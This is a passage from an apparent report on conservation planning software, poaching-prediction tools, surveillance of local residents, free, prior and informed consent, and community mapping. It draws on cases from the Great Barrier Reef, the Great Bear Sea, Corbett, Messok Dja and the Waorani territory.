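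Marxan then searched for sets of no-take zones that met the goals. It had about 16,000 planning units to work with, according to MPA News, a newsletter on marine protected areas. When staff gave it only ecological data, it tended to select places where bioregions met, because a zone there could count towards several targets. Hugh Possingham, who helped create Marxan, told Day that the authority ran the program for years without including costs, which he considered a big waste of time. Later runs included social and economic data. The staff chose one of Marxan's many solutions as a starting point and used other planning methods to draw the remaining zones.

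The authority's staff collected data on commercial and recreational fishing, shipping lanes, ports, anchorages, shipwrecks and native title claims. Much of the commercial fishing data came from logbooks that recorded catches in squares about 54 kilometres wide, too coarse to show which reef a boat had used. About halfway through, the authority obtained satellite tracks of trawlers, which showed that the planned no-take zones covered popular trawling grounds. It moved many of the zone boundaries to avoid those grounds. No other fishery on the reef had satellite tracking at the time, so trawler owners had an advantage unrelated to how much they stood to lose.

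Some uses were not in any database. Leanne Fernandes, who managed the rezoning programme, told MPA News that Marxan was only a starting point, because information such as where recreational fishers liked to go was in people's heads. The public made about 31,500 submissions in two rounds of consultation. GBRMPA's *The Representative Areas Programme* reports that the second round alone brought in about 5,800 maps.

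Between the draft and the final plan, the authority made 94 changes, 66 of them to accommodate fishing. Negotiations continued until shortly before the environment minister presented the plan to Parliament in December 2003. The Queensland Seafood Industry Association asked for changes in twelve more areas, and the minister told the authority to consider them. One official told Day that the authority had conceded "seven and a half" before he advised its leaders to stop, because further concessions would have undermined the plan's ecological purpose.

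Fishers therefore had a lot of influence but no formal veto. The final decision belonged to the minister and Parliament. Because an election was approaching, the authority had only four months to analyse more than 21,000 submissions and revise the plan.

The Traditional Owners, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander groups with inherited rights and duties over particular areas, had no veto over the zones either. The authority held more than 100 meetings with Indigenous communities and placed several no-take zones in the far north on Traditional Owners' advice. The final plan recognised that zoning did not override native title rights to hunt, fish and gather. But some people at the meetings asked why the plan had no "cultural layer" and could not protect a place only for its cultural importance. Day acknowledges that officials expected Indigenous groups to work to the government's timetable,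 while many participants would have preferred to discuss proposals with their group before commenting.

Many fishers felt that the authority had ignored them, and some believed it had deliberately closed their favourite grounds. One commercial fisher told Day that fishers might have halved the draft plan's impact on their industry, but that conservation groups and scientists had influenced the outcome far more.

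Fishers also received compensation. The authority had estimated the loss at A$2.8 million a year, based on the net value of fish production in the areas to be closed. The government first budgeted A$10 million for affected fishers and businesses, but kept widening the scheme under political pressure until it cost about A$250 million. That is roughly 89 times the estimated annual loss, although the estimate left out businesses on shore. The fishers could make the government pay partly because they had votes in contested seats and a well-organised industry association.

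Avoiding fishing grounds may also have reduced the ecological benefits. Devillers and colleagues (2015) called the rezoning exemplary but found that protection was uneven between bioregions. They warned that some no-take zones might be in places unsuitable for trawling, where the species could differ from those in areas still open to trawlers.

### The Great Bear Sea

The Great Bear Sea, which planners call the Northern Shelf Bioregion, lies off Canada's Pacific coast. According to the Great Bear Sea MPA Network, the governments of 17 coastal First Nations, British Columbia and Canada developed the region's network of marine protected areas together and govern it jointly. The network covers 30% of the region.

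The partners' planning team set targets for 195 priority species, including salmon and herring, which are central to First Nations' food and culture. Canadian Geographic reports that the team gave cultural priorities, such as archaeological sites and clam gardens (beaches that people have built up to grow more shellfish), the same weight as ecological targets. It overlaid the ecological and cultural maps to find places that mattered for both, then adjusted boundaries to reduce losses to fishing while keeping the zones large enough and close enough together to work as a network. The plan therefore included cultural information from the start, whereas on the Great Barrier Reef people were still asking for it during consultation.

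The governing partners, fishers and other stakeholders then reviewed the first full draft for a year, according to the Great Bear Sea MPA Network's *Planning Process*. The team revised it in 2021, and the partners endorsed the plan in February 2023. The plan recommends high protection, with no commercial or recreational fishing, for 20–50% of the network, or 6–15% of the whole region. The rest of the network would allow selected uses.

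Joint government gives First Nations more power than consultation does, because they help write the plan as well as comment on it. Whether a single nation can veto a zone in its waters depends on what the partners' agreements say about disputes.

Dallas Smith, president of the Nanwakolas Council, which represents several of the First Nations, praised the plan when the partners endorsed it. He linked it to long-term funding, jobs and bringing people home to healthier communities. His statement appeared in an official announcement, the Government of Canada's *Marine Protected Area Network partners endorse plan* (2023). It is good evidence that one Indigenous leader supported the plan, but weak evidence of how residents or commercial fishers judged it.

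Governments did not use an earlier plan for the region. The Living Oceans Society, a Canadian conservation charity, ran Marxan there with about 32,000 planning units and 93 layers of data. It looked for places that appeared repeatedly over hundreds or thousands of runs and ignored the program's single best solution. It began sending its findings to the provincial and federal governments in 2000, but the two governments had still not begun joint planning when MPA News interviewed the project's manager several years later.

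### Why many plans go unused

Araújo (2025) argues in *Conflicting rationalities limit the uptake of spatial conservation prioritizations* that such failures are common. Planning programs usually look for the most effective way to meet biodiversity targets, and sometimes the cheapest. Politicians also have to consider what communities need and whether influential people will support the result. They may see a plan that ignores these concerns as an attempt by scientists to take over the decision. Araújo cites a review of 2,456 case studies, only 6% of which considered social dimensions.

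He recommends that planners involve communities, landowners and officials at every stage, from collecting data to managing the reserve. These groups would compare several scenarios instead of receiving a single best map, and government agencies would broker deals among them.

Uptake may be higher than Araújo suggests. In an online survey, people who had worked on prioritizations reported that 74% of the prioritizations intended for use had led to action on the ground. But people whose plans succeeded may have been more likely to respond, and "action" can mean much less than a new protected area.

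Low uptake limits both the harm and the good that planning software can do, because a plan that nobody adopts can neither displace a village nor keep its fishing grounds open. The plans that governments do adopt may not be the fairest ones. If adoption depends on support from influential people, a plan that puts most of its losses on herders with little political influence could pass more easily than one that closes a commercial fishery. This is an inference from Araújo's argument and the Australian negotiations, and nobody has tested it by comparing adopted plans with rejected ones.

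There is even less evidence about AI-selected protected areas. Marxan does not learn from data, the published tests of CAPTAIN produced plans only on a computer, and officials drew the boundaries in the eviction cases from Loliondo to Lake Bogoria. These sources therefore document no case in which an AI-selected area led to displacement. This offers limited reassurance, because AI selection is new and reports of evictions can take decades to appear.

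### How PAWS predicts poaching

Patrol software has a more direct effect on people, because rangers can act on its predictions the same week. The best-documented example is the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS), which uses machine learning to predict where rangers will find signs of poaching. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, describe how it works:

1. The program divides a park into squares one kilometre across. For each square, it records features such as slope, forest cover, animal density and the distance to rivers, roads, patrol posts and villages.
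2. It adds rangers' records, usually in three-month periods. A square counts as positive if rangers found a snare, a cartridge or another sign of poaching there, and as negative if they did not.
3. It trains several models on different parts of the data. A snare proves that somebody set one, but finding nothing may only mean that rangers hardly looked. Each model therefore leaves out negative records from squares where patrols fell below a certain distance, and keeps all the positive ones.
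4. It combines the models to predict the chance of finding poaching in each square for a given amount of patrolling, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
5. A second program plans patrol routes that start and end at a ranger post.

The route planner can reduce the value of squares where the prediction is uncertain:

value of patrolling a square = predicted chance of a find × (1 − β × uncertainty)

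Uncertainty and β, which sets how cautious the plan is, both range from 0 to 1. Suppose Square A has a 30% chance of a find and an uncertainty of 0.1, while Square B has a 40% chance and an uncertainty of 0.6. If β is 0, B is worth more to the planner, at 0.40 against 0.30. If β is 1, A is worth more, at 0.27 against 0.16.

Xu and colleagues report that taking uncertainty into account increased snare detection by 30% on average. That figure comes from scoring the planned routes with the model's own predictions, not from counting snares that rangers found in a forest.

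### The field tests

The field tests checked the software's predictions of poaching risk but not its patrol routes. Xu and colleagues chose areas that rangers had rarely patrolled in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They sorted the areas by predicted risk and asked rangers to patrol them without revealing the predictions. The table shows the share of patrolled squares where rangers found signs of poaching.

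| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, November–December 2017 | 33% | 24% | 20% |
| Murchison Falls, January–March 2018 | 47% | 21% | 8% |
| Srepok, December 2018–January 2019 | 33% | 13% | 0% |
| Srepok, February–March 2019 | 32% | 8% | 0% |

The Cambodian results are more convincing than the Ugandan ones. In the first Ugandan test, rangers walked about three times as far per square in high-risk areas as in low-risk ones, which gave them more chances to find something. They made more finds per kilometre in the low-risk areas, though they made only two finds there. In the first Srepok test, rangers covered similar distances per square in both kinds of area and found nothing in the low-risk ones.

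Rangers at Srepok removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month of testing PAWS, compared with 200 or 300 in a typical month. Some of the increase may have come from searching neglected places, regardless of the model's predictions. The tests had no comparison group of rangers choosing their own routes, so they do not show how much PAWS adds to rangers' experience. In Uganda, the rangers had put more effort into the high-risk areas without being told where they were. This suggests the rangers already knew much of what the model had learned.

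PAWS was designed for wide use. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes work to build it into SMART, a program for recording patrols that more than 800 protected areas had adopted. That figure includes every protected area that had adopted SMART, whether or not it used PAWS's predictions to send out patrols.

### When records send rangers back

Patrol records show where rangers found poaching, which depends partly on where they looked. Suppose people set equal numbers of snares near two villages, and each patrol has a 10% chance of finding one. If rangers visit Village A more often because it is closer to their post, they will probably record more snares there.

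| | Village A | Village B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols in the first season | 80 | 20 |
| Patrols that find a snare | 8 | 2 |
| Next season's patrols, based on total finds | 80 | 20 |
| Next season's patrols, based on finds per patrol | 50 | 50 |

A manager who assigns patrols by total finds will keep sending most of them to Village A, and each season's records will seem to justify the choice. Village A's residents will face more searches and arrests than their neighbours, even though both villages hunt equally.

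PAWS accounts for patrol effort, so it avoids the simplest version of this mistake. In Murchison Falls, it predicted little poaching in several heavily patrolled places, which would send rangers elsewhere. But the correction works poorly where there are few records, and a cautious route planner avoids those places. Xu and colleagues point out that managers could instead use the uncertainty map to send patrols where data are lacking.

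Better data would not settle whether the patrols are fair. One of PAWS's inputs is distance to villages, so it can learn to associate living near a village with crime. It also treats all signs of poaching alike, whether somebody set a snare to feed a family or to supply a trader. Xu and colleagues measured what rangers found, but not whom they stopped or how they treated those people. Their study therefore does not show that PAWS caused repeated patrols of the same villages, but if PAWS did, the study could not have detected the effect on residents.

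### Cameras and drones at Corbett

The conservation social scientist Trishant Simlai asked residents around Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India about surveillance. He spent 14 months there in 2018 and 2019, interviewed 270 people, and published the results in 2024 with Chris Sandbrook and others. The study covers drones and camera traps, which take a picture when something moves. Wildlife managers use both to monitor animals, but both can also record people without AI.

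Women from nearby villages go into the forest to collect firewood and grass, which they have a legal right to do. Many also go there to talk freely and get away from violence or drinking at home. According to the University of Cambridge, where Simlai works, rangers deliberately flew drones over women to frighten them out of the forest. Sanctuary Nature Foundation's *Negotiating The Gaze* describes a woman who fell and hurt herself while trying to hide from a drone.

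The cameras changed women's behaviour even when nobody meant to watch them. Women usually sing as they work, partly to keep elephants and tigers away, but some told Simlai that they sang and talked more quietly near cameras because they did not know who might be watching or listening. This could make them more likely to surprise a tiger. A tiger later killed one of the women he had interviewed, although that does not show that a camera contributed to her death.

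In another case, a camera trap photographed a woman going to the toilet, and people shared the picture in local Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Villagers responded by destroying camera traps, according to *Wildlife monitoring tech used to harass, spy on women in India*.

Interviews around one reserve show how such abuse can happen, though not how common it is elsewhere. In Mongabay India's *Trishant Simlai on challenging the exploitative nature of conservation surveillance* (2025), Simlai said that even the most junior forest staff in India could see camera-trap pictures, and that many of them knew men in the villages. A woman who complained might first have to explain what she was doing in the forest.

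Simlai also thought the press had sensationalised his findings by implying that the state had ordered officials to spy on women. The forest department accused him of breaking the terms of his research permit. He replied that the permit covered a separate study of the department's staff, and he did not need its permission to interview villagers outside the reserve.

Simlai considers the technology important for conservation and does not want to ban it, but he wants laws and guidelines on its use. A friend worried that researchers would then have to ask villages and their assemblies for permission before putting up cameras, and Simlai thought that they should.

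## Field evidence on free, prior and informed consent

Simlai thinks researchers should ask villages before putting up cameras. This is an application of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), a principle that international law already recognises for much bigger decisions. Governments accept the principle more readily than they accept a community's refusal. Evidence on how consent works in practice comes mostly from investigations and case studies, which can show why a consent process failed but not how often such processes fail.

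### The legal texts

The UN General Assembly adopted the main text, the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, in 2007. Four of its articles apply most directly to protected areas:

- Article 10 forbids forced removal. Any relocation requires the people's consent and an agreement on fair compensation.
- Article 19 requires states to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them.
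- Article 28 gives them a right to redress for land that others took, used or damaged without their consent.
- Article 32 repeats the duty in Article 19 for projects that affect their land or resources.

The declaration is not a treaty, so it does not bind states directly, but it has influenced laws that do. A United Nations review of its first ten years found that the declaration had influenced the constitutions of Ecuador, Kenya and Bolivia. Kenya's constitution took effect in 2010 but did not prevent later evictions of the Ogiek.

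Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, is a binding treaty, but only about two dozen states have ratified it. It requires them to consult Indigenous and tribal peoples "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent". The convention normally requires consent for relocation, but a state that cannot get it may go ahead after a legal procedure such as a public inquiry. Article 10 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples also requires consent for relocation and has no such exception.

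Two regional human rights bodies have required more than the treaty does. In *Saramaka v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that a large development project with a major impact on a people's territory needs their consent as well as consultation. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted the same test in the Endorois case, which concerned a game reserve.

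The Convention on Biological Diversity is less direct. Article 8(j) only calls on governments to seek the "approval and involvement" of people whose traditional knowledge others want to use, although Dialogue Earth's *AI governance must respect Indigenous peoples* lists the treaty among the agreements that enshrine FPIC. Later decisions extended this to land. A 2004 programme of work, for example, calls for prior informed consent before an Indigenous community is resettled because of a protected area.

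Governments under the convention still choose among three phrases for consent, according to national circumstances: "free, prior and informed consent", "prior and informed consent" and "approval and involvement".

### What the four words require

Consent is *free* if nobody has obtained it by threats, bribes or manipulation. Earlier violence can act as a threat even if officials make none at the meeting. If rangers beat people in the forest last month, a villager may reasonably fear objecting to the rangers' new park.

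*Prior* means early enough for the answer to change the decision. A meeting held a week before a minister signs a decree probably comes after the decision has been made. The people concerned also need time to consult each other, which may mean waiting until herders return from a distant pasture.

People are *informed* if they know where the boundary would run, what the rules would forbid, who would enforce them and for how long, and what the alternatives are. They need this information in their own language, and it needs to cover the likely losses as well as the jobs. *Consent* is a collective decision they make through their own institutions. They can say yes, say no, or set conditions.

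A proper process usually goes roughly as follows. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's 2016 manual on FPIC sets out a similar sequence.

1. The organisers find out who owns, uses or has a claim to the area, including people who come only in some seasons.
2. They ask those people how they make decisions, and agree with them on a timetable, languages and who will speak for whom.
3. They explain the proposal and its alternatives, and pay for advisers whom the community chooses.
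4. They leave, so that people can discuss it without outsiders.
5. Both sides negotiate, and the organisers change the proposal or drop it.
6. They record the decision with its conditions, and the community keeps a copy.
7. They check that everyone is keeping to the conditions, and ask again if the plan changes.

Many consultations go straight from a short version of step 3 to a signature sheet. An attendance list from such a meeting records who was there, but some project files contain little else as evidence of consent.

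### What happens after a refusal

Suppose a ministry spends a year in honest talks about a reserve on a people's hunting grounds, and the people refuse. If the ministry only has to seek their consent, it may go ahead provided it can justify the restriction, but if it has to obtain their consent, it must drop the plan.

Governments generally prefer the weaker reading, and the words "in order to obtain" in Articles 19 and 32 give that reading some support. James Anaya, then the UN special rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, wrote in 2009 that Article 19 did not create a general veto, but that some measures, including relocation, do require consent. The UN's Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples complained in 2018 that arguing over the word "veto" mostly undermined the legitimacy of FPIC.

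People disagree about whether consent should include a right to refuse, though "veto" may be an unhelpful word for it. This right changes the negotiation even before anyone uses it, because officials who can proceed without consent have little reason to move a protected area's boundary. But it could also let a small community block protection for a forest that holds the last population of a species or keeps a river clean for thousands of people downstream. A state might reasonably want to make the final decision in such a case.

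The *Saramaka* test is a sensible compromise because it requires consent where the impact is major. Removing people from their homes is clearly a major impact, and a ban on the hunting, grazing or fishing they live by should count as one too. A rule against picking one rare orchid probably shouldn't. But somebody has to judge how large the impact is, and a ministry that wants to create a park is badly placed to do so.

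### People who are not legally Indigenous

Many herders, fishers and farmers do not identify as Indigenous, or live under governments that refuse to recognise them as such. The Saramaka descend from Africans who escaped slavery in Suriname, and the court protected them as a tribal people because they had their own customs and a close tie to their land. People who cannot claim Indigenous or tribal status have weaker rights. The UN's 2018 declaration on the rights of peasants, which also covers herders and fishers, requires states to consult these groups in good faith but does not give them a right to withhold consent.

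Dialogue Earth describes FPIC as best practice for all local communities, even though Indigenous peoples are its original focus. But the Inuit Circumpolar Council, which represents about 180,000 Inuit, argues that "local communities" has no clear legal meaning and that equating it with "Indigenous Peoples" erodes existing protections. The council's chair, Aluki Kotierk, objected to people confusing rights holders with stakeholders in Eye on the Arctic's *Inuit, Sámi urge COP17 to protect distinct Indigenous rights* (2026). The Sámi Parliament in Finland raised a similar concern.

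Pathak-Broome (2025), in *Indigenous Peoples and Local Communities at CBD SB8j-1*, describes the opposite fear, that a sharp distinction between Indigenous peoples and local communities in a UN text could weaken the rights of both, because the law in many countries does not distinguish between them. She works for the ICCA Consortium, an association that supports land conserved by its own communities.

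Both fears are reasonable, and a planner can respect both. Funders can make their money conditional on consent from anyone who would lose a home or livelihood to a protected area, without declaring that everyone has the same legal rights. A coastal village would then get a say it lacks today, and an Indigenous people would keep a claim that still holds if the funder changes.

### The Article 8(j) body

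The same dispute affected the talks on the biodiversity convention's new permanent body for Indigenous peoples and local communities. Governments agreed at COP16 in Colombia in 2024 to create the body in place of an ad hoc working group. Down To Earth's *CBD's new body outlines plan to ensure participation of indigenous, local communities* calls it the first of its kind under any multilateral environmental agreement. Governments nominate one of its two co-chairs and Indigenous representatives nominate the other, according to JURIST's *COP16 adopts agreements to empower indigenous communities and safeguard global biodiversity* (2024).

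The body advises the convention's members, who still make the decisions. It therefore gives Indigenous peoples a stronger voice in global policy but no power to refuse a particular park.

Delegates to the Convention on Biological Diversity's Subsidiary Body on Article 8(j) could not agree on how the body should work at its first meeting, in Panama in October 2025. The draft rules, the Convention's *Modus operandi of the Subsidiary Body on Article 8(j)* (2025), show rival versions of the disputed text in square brackets. In one version, Indigenous peoples and local communities would nominate their co-chair through their own governance structures. In others, only organisations officially registered in their countries or endorsed by governments could do so. Under a registration rule, a government that denies having any Indigenous peoples could have excluded them by refusing to register their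 organisations.

In October 2026, COP17 approved operating rules for the Indigenous Peoples body, called the Sevan Guidelines. The Convention on Biological Diversity secretariat called them a major step, and PAN.am's *COP17 approves operating rules for Indigenous Peoples body* (2026) reports that Armenia's environment minister, who presided over the conference, called the decision historic. Indigenous negotiators did not get the explicit recognition they had wanted for the seven sociocultural regions they use to choose representatives, but they believed the compromise would still let them use their own governance systems, according to Goodlede's *Indigenous peoples and local communities solidify decision-making powers at COP17* (2026), which summarises a Mongabay report.

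The Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations in four countries, was much more critical. *Var COP17 ett historiskt genombrott för urfolk* (Westerlund, 2026) quotes Eirik Larsen, the head of its human rights department, who thought the negotiations looked like a coordinated attack on Indigenous peoples' distinct legal status. His complaint and the negotiators' optimism can both be justified, because a people can gain a permanent seat while the legal category that entitles it to the seat becomes vaguer. *COP17 Celebrates Indigenous Leaders Amid Demand for Greater Inclusion in Biodiversity Decisions* (Paul, 2026) reports that other Indigenous leaders at the conference complained that governments often consult them without treating them as partners.

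In Panama, the body also sent COP17 a draft of voluntary guidelines, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Proposed elements for the guidelines related to Tasks 1.1 and 1.2* (2025), which could directly affect planning software. One paragraph would apply FPIC to the design of spatial plans, before anyone proposes a particular reserve, but delegates left it in brackets. They did agree on wording about measures "with a view to obtaining" consent before a government creates, expands or changes a protected area. The next sentence of that paragraph is stronger, calling for governments to obtain consent through good-faith consultations, so either side of the veto dispute could quote the paragraph.

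Delegates also failed to agree on whether Indigenous and traditional territories should count towards Target 3 without becoming protected areas or OECMs. Pathak-Broome reports that some governments feared this would undermine the target. Counting these territories would remove one reason for a ministry to propose a park in a forest that a community already looks after.

### Messok Dja

Messok Dja is a forest of roughly 1,450 square kilometres in the northern Republic of Congo, near the Cameroon border. Elephants, gorillas and chimpanzees live there, and Baka people use it for hunting and gathering. The conservation organisation WWF worked with the government on a plan to make the forest a protected area. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) supported the plan as part of a larger conservation project in the region.

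In 2018 Baka villagers complained to UNDP, with help from Survival International. They said that nobody had obtained their consent to the park, and that ecoguards, WWF-supported rangers who patrolled the area, had beaten them and kept them out of the forest. The park did not legally exist yet, but people were already losing food and medicine because they were afraid to enter the forest.

In findings published in 2020, UNDP's Social and Environmental Compliance Unit concluded that UNDP had broken its own standards, which required the Baka's consent, and had not properly assessed the risks to them. It also considered the allegations of violence credible. The unit did not rule on individual guards, because its job was to decide whether UNDP had followed its rules. Its findings are still strong evidence on consent, because UNDP's own investigators had no obvious reason to find against their employer.

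WWF said that the park would go ahead only if the communities agreed, but the formal consent process began when planning for the park was already well under way. Even a carefully run meeting could hardly have produced free consent while people feared the guards, because a family might have agreed to stop the beatings rather than because it wanted the park.

The European Commission suspended funding for the park's creation in 2020. WWF had already asked an independent panel, led by former UN human rights chief Navi Pillay, to examine its work in several countries. The panel reported in November 2020 that it had found no evidence that WWF staff directed or took part in abuses, but that WWF had repeatedly failed to meet its own human rights commitments. WWF accepted the recommendations and promised stronger safeguards.

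The plan for the park stalled. In practice, the Baka's lack of consent mattered only after a complaint, an international campaign and two years of investigation had made the project awkward for its funders. A community with no outside allies would have found it much harder to stall the plan. Stopping the park also did not give the Baka secure rights to the forest, which the government could still hand to somebody else.

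### Thaidene Nëné

The Łutsël K'é Dene First Nation, in Canada's Northwest Territories, had a better experience, although it took half a century. Around 1970 the Canadian government proposed a national park on the East Arm of Great Slave Lake, where the Dene hunt and fish. Chief Pierre Catholique refused to sign, and Canada did not create the park.

The First Nation reopened talks in the 2000s, when mining companies were taking an interest in the area. This time it helped design the protected area. In February 2019, 88% of those who voted were in favour, and the parties signed agreements that August. The protected area, Thaidene Nëné, covers about 26,000 square kilometres. Members of the First Nation kept their rights to hunt, fish and trap there. The First Nation governs it jointly with the federal and territorial governments, and a C$30 million trust fund helps pay for its share of the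 work.

The refusal did not give the Dene full control, because the government kept some of the land reserved for a possible park. The Dene had treaty rights, experienced negotiators and a government that usually obeys its courts, none of which the Baka could count on. But after rejecting one park, the Dene later agreed to a much larger protected area on terms they had helped write, which shows that a right to refuse does not have to rule out conservation.

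### How consent processes go wrong

Messok Dja is an example of the most basic failure, which is asking for consent too late. By the time officials have chosen a boundary, they have usually spent money on surveys and promised a donor some number of hectares. Residents can then bargain over access or jobs, but not over whether to have a park. CAPTAIN's feedback design has a mild version of this problem, since residents first see a map that the program has already drawn.

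Organisers can also ask the wrong people. The Philippines has required FPIC by law since 1997, yet the Forest Peoples Programme, a human rights organisation, has documented complaints that companies dealt with compliant leaders whom the community had not chosen. Even legitimate leaders may know little about part of what is at stake. For example, a council of older men can agree to close a shore where only women gather shellfish, believing that the community has given up little. The commission on Ngorongoro found that officials had made the opposite mistake by bypassing elders whom residents trusted.

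Communities asked for their consent often receive one-sided information. In 2010, officials in Vietnam's Lam Dong province asked 78 villages to consent to a UN-backed scheme that would pay for keeping forests standing. RECOFTC, a forestry organisation based in Bangkok, evaluated the meetings and found that villagers had too little time to discuss the scheme among themselves and heard little about its possible risks and costs. Nearly everyone agreed, but under those conditions their agreement is very weak evidence that they wanted the scheme.

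Nobody seems to have measured how common these failures are across protected areas, but the cases suggest that a reviewer should ask for the dates of the first meeting with the community and the first boundary map. Comparing the two would take a few minutes and reveal many consent processes that started late.

### Consent to an AI planning tool

In 2026 Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a Chadian activist and former chair of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, told Dialogue Earth that world leaders should require Indigenous peoples' consent for any AI software, policy or infrastructure that affects them, their land or their data. She would apply this requirement at every stage, from mining the minerals for computers to using the finished tool in a community.

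Others have made narrower demands. Mongabay (2026) quotes Kate Finn, an Osage citizen who directs the Tallgrass Institute, as saying that Indigenous peoples around the world want their consent respected before anyone builds data centres on their land. Neither woman opposes AI, and Ibrahim thinks it could be a powerful ally if Indigenous peoples can use it on their own terms.

One practical objection to applying Ibrahim's rule to planning software is that a single run of Marxan or CAPTAIN can cover the territories of hundreds of communities and arguably affects them all. If a region has 50 communities and each independently has a 95% chance of agreeing to the analysis, the chance that all agree is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. One refusal would also stop the other 49 from using the results, even if they wanted evidence against a mine. Researchers could not have made the global map of industrial threats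 to Indigenous land under such a rule.

This is a good objection to asking 50 communities for one joint answer. It is much weaker if each community answers for its own territory, because a planner can exclude the territories of the two or three that refuse and run the program for the rest. It is also weak against asking for consent later, when the ministry wants to act on the map. It is therefore more useful to ask which steps need consent, and from whom.

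| Step | When a community's consent is needed |
|---|---|
| Collecting data | For interviews, traditional knowledge, and cameras, drones or detailed mapping on its territory |
| Setting objectives | Before a plan meant for action can select its territory |
| Publishing the map | If the map shows sensitive places or a proposed boundary on its territory |
| Legal designation | Always |

Planners can reasonably use coarse, publicly available satellite data at the first step without seeking consent, since asking every community the data cover would achieve little. This exception does not extend to detailed mapping. Ibrahim warned in a study for the Permanent Forum that drones, satellites and mapping tools can expose sacred sites if their users do not consult people first. The draft biodiversity guidelines would likewise let communities decide what information to share or withhold. A refusal to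 share must not count against a community, though. If it keeps its hunting grounds off the map, the planner should lock the area out of selection rather than leave it blank, because the program would treat a blank area as unused and cheap.

Regional objectives, such as protecting 20% of each forest type, need wide participation but can't depend on every community's approval. Whether the program may select a particular territory is a separate question, and it is better to ask the community early. Removing one territory at the end can change the plan for the whole region, and officials who have already announced that plan will not want to accept a refusal. An exploratory analysis that nobody intends to use for drawing boundaries can go ahead without asking.

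Publishing a precise map can do harm even if the government never creates the proposed reserve. The map may lead poachers to rare animals, or persuade a donor to pay for guards in a forest whose residents have not heard of the plan. Communities should see such a map before publication and be able to keep it private. A map with cells 100 kilometres wide carries much less risk.

Legally designating a park requires separate consent, even if people have already let a researcher record a grazing route or agreed to have a pasture included in a program's analysis. To give informed consent, they need to know what the cost layer left out, which areas the planner locked out and what the plan would look like without their land. Few villages could check any of this alone. Lars Ailo Bongo, who leads a research group on AI for the Sámi, told Mongabay that AI could help communities build models based on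 their own views and argue on more equal terms with better-funded organisations. He also said that the Sámi lacked the money to hire developers, so anyone seeking their consent may have to pay for an analyst they choose.

Software complicates consent further because planners can rerun it whenever they get new data. An updated model might recommend a larger reserve, or patrols along a path that was quiet when the community signed. The community's consent to the old boundary and rules does not cover the new ones, so the ministry would have to ask again.

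## Field evidence on participatory mapping and control of data

People can judge a proposed reserve much better if they can compare its boundary with a map of the places they use. Official maps often leave those places out, so some communities make their own. A detailed map can help a community defend its land, but it can also show outsiders where to find a burial ground or a rare animal. Communities therefore need control over who holds the data and how it is used.

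### How a community makes a map

The Waorani, an Indigenous people of the Ecuadorian Amazon, began mapping their territory around 2015 to defend it against new oil drilling. Digital Democracy, a non-profit organisation that builds software with Indigenous communities, describes how they did it:

1. The Waorani mapping team met each village to agree on the conditions and methods.
2. Villagers drew their territory by hand. Elders often told the others where to put rivers and important places, and men and women sometimes drew separate maps.
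3. The team taught local technicians to use GPS.
4. The technicians walked the land with elders, checked the drawings, and recorded places such as palm swamps, fishing spots and the mineral licks where animals gather.
5. They entered the points into Mapeo, a free program that works offline, and added stories and history.
6. The team took a draft back to the village for checking, then printed copies for every family.

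The finished maps use more than 150 symbols, for features ranging from jaguar paths to the nests of flying ants. By the end of 2018, the team had mapped with 18 of 52 villages. At that pace, mapping with the other 34 would have taken six or seven more years, which is a problem for any government hoping to finish its planning by 2030.

Communities need to agree on a map's purpose before they draw it, because the purpose determines what to record. A land claim needs an outer boundary and evidence of long occupation, while a conservation planner needs to know where people hunt and in which months. Forest Peoples Programme's *Participatory mapping* (2026) says that outside technicians are often essential at first, but advises that the community should have firm control.

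Maps of seasonal and shared use need to record more than boundaries. The record for a pasture might list the two clans that graze it from November to March and a third group that may water its animals there in a drought. Neighbours can walk their shared boundaries together and mark any stretch they disagree about as disputed. The community also has to decide which places to put on a public map, which to keep on a private one, and which not to record at all. It is best to decide this before the fieldwork, because GPS points are easy to copy.

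### The Waorani maps in court

In 2012 Ecuador's government consulted Amazonian peoples about new oil concessions, and sixteen Waorani communities later challenged that consultation in court. *Maps in Court* (Faciolince, 2019) contains an account of the case by Aliya Ryan, an anthropologist who worked on the mapping. The Waorani complained of rushed meetings, technical language, missing translations, and too little notice for people who had to travel for days on foot and by canoe.

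In April 2019 the judge ruled that the consultation had not been free, prior or informed. A higher court upheld the decision in July, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ecuador* (2019). The ruling barred the government from auctioning, exploring or drilling Block 22, an oil block of about 200,000 hectares.

The Waorani's maps showed the court where the block overlapped their communities, and marked sacred waterfalls, burial sites and palm groves that their ancestors had planted. According to Cultural Survival, the Waorani leader Oswando Nenquimo said the government's map, by contrast, showed only oil blocks and looked empty. Their lawyer, María Espinosa, called the maps fundamental to the court's understanding of what land meant to the Waorani.

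However, Ryan and Espinosa were both on the Waorani's side. The ruling also rested on how officials had run the consultation, which people who attended the meetings could have testified to without a map. The maps probably helped the judge see what was at stake, but a single case cannot show that the Waorani would have lost without them.

The judge excluded four of the sixteen communities because their main villages lay outside Block 22, even though the maps showed that people's hunting and fishing grounds extended far beyond their villages. Planners make the same mistake when they locate people only by their homes.

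The victory has not ended the dispute. In July 2026 the Waorani held a hearing with Ecuador's ombudsman to object that the government had put Block 22 back into its oil investment plans, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ecuador* (2026). Amazon Frontlines' *Southeast Round threatens more than 2.12 million hectares of Indigenous territories* (2026) reports that the government plans to offer 14 new oil blocks, and that the ombudsman's office found that planning for Block 22 without consultation infringed the Waorani's rights. Espinosa works for Amazon Frontlines, so the organisation is not a neutral source.

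### Satellite alerts and paid patrols in Peru

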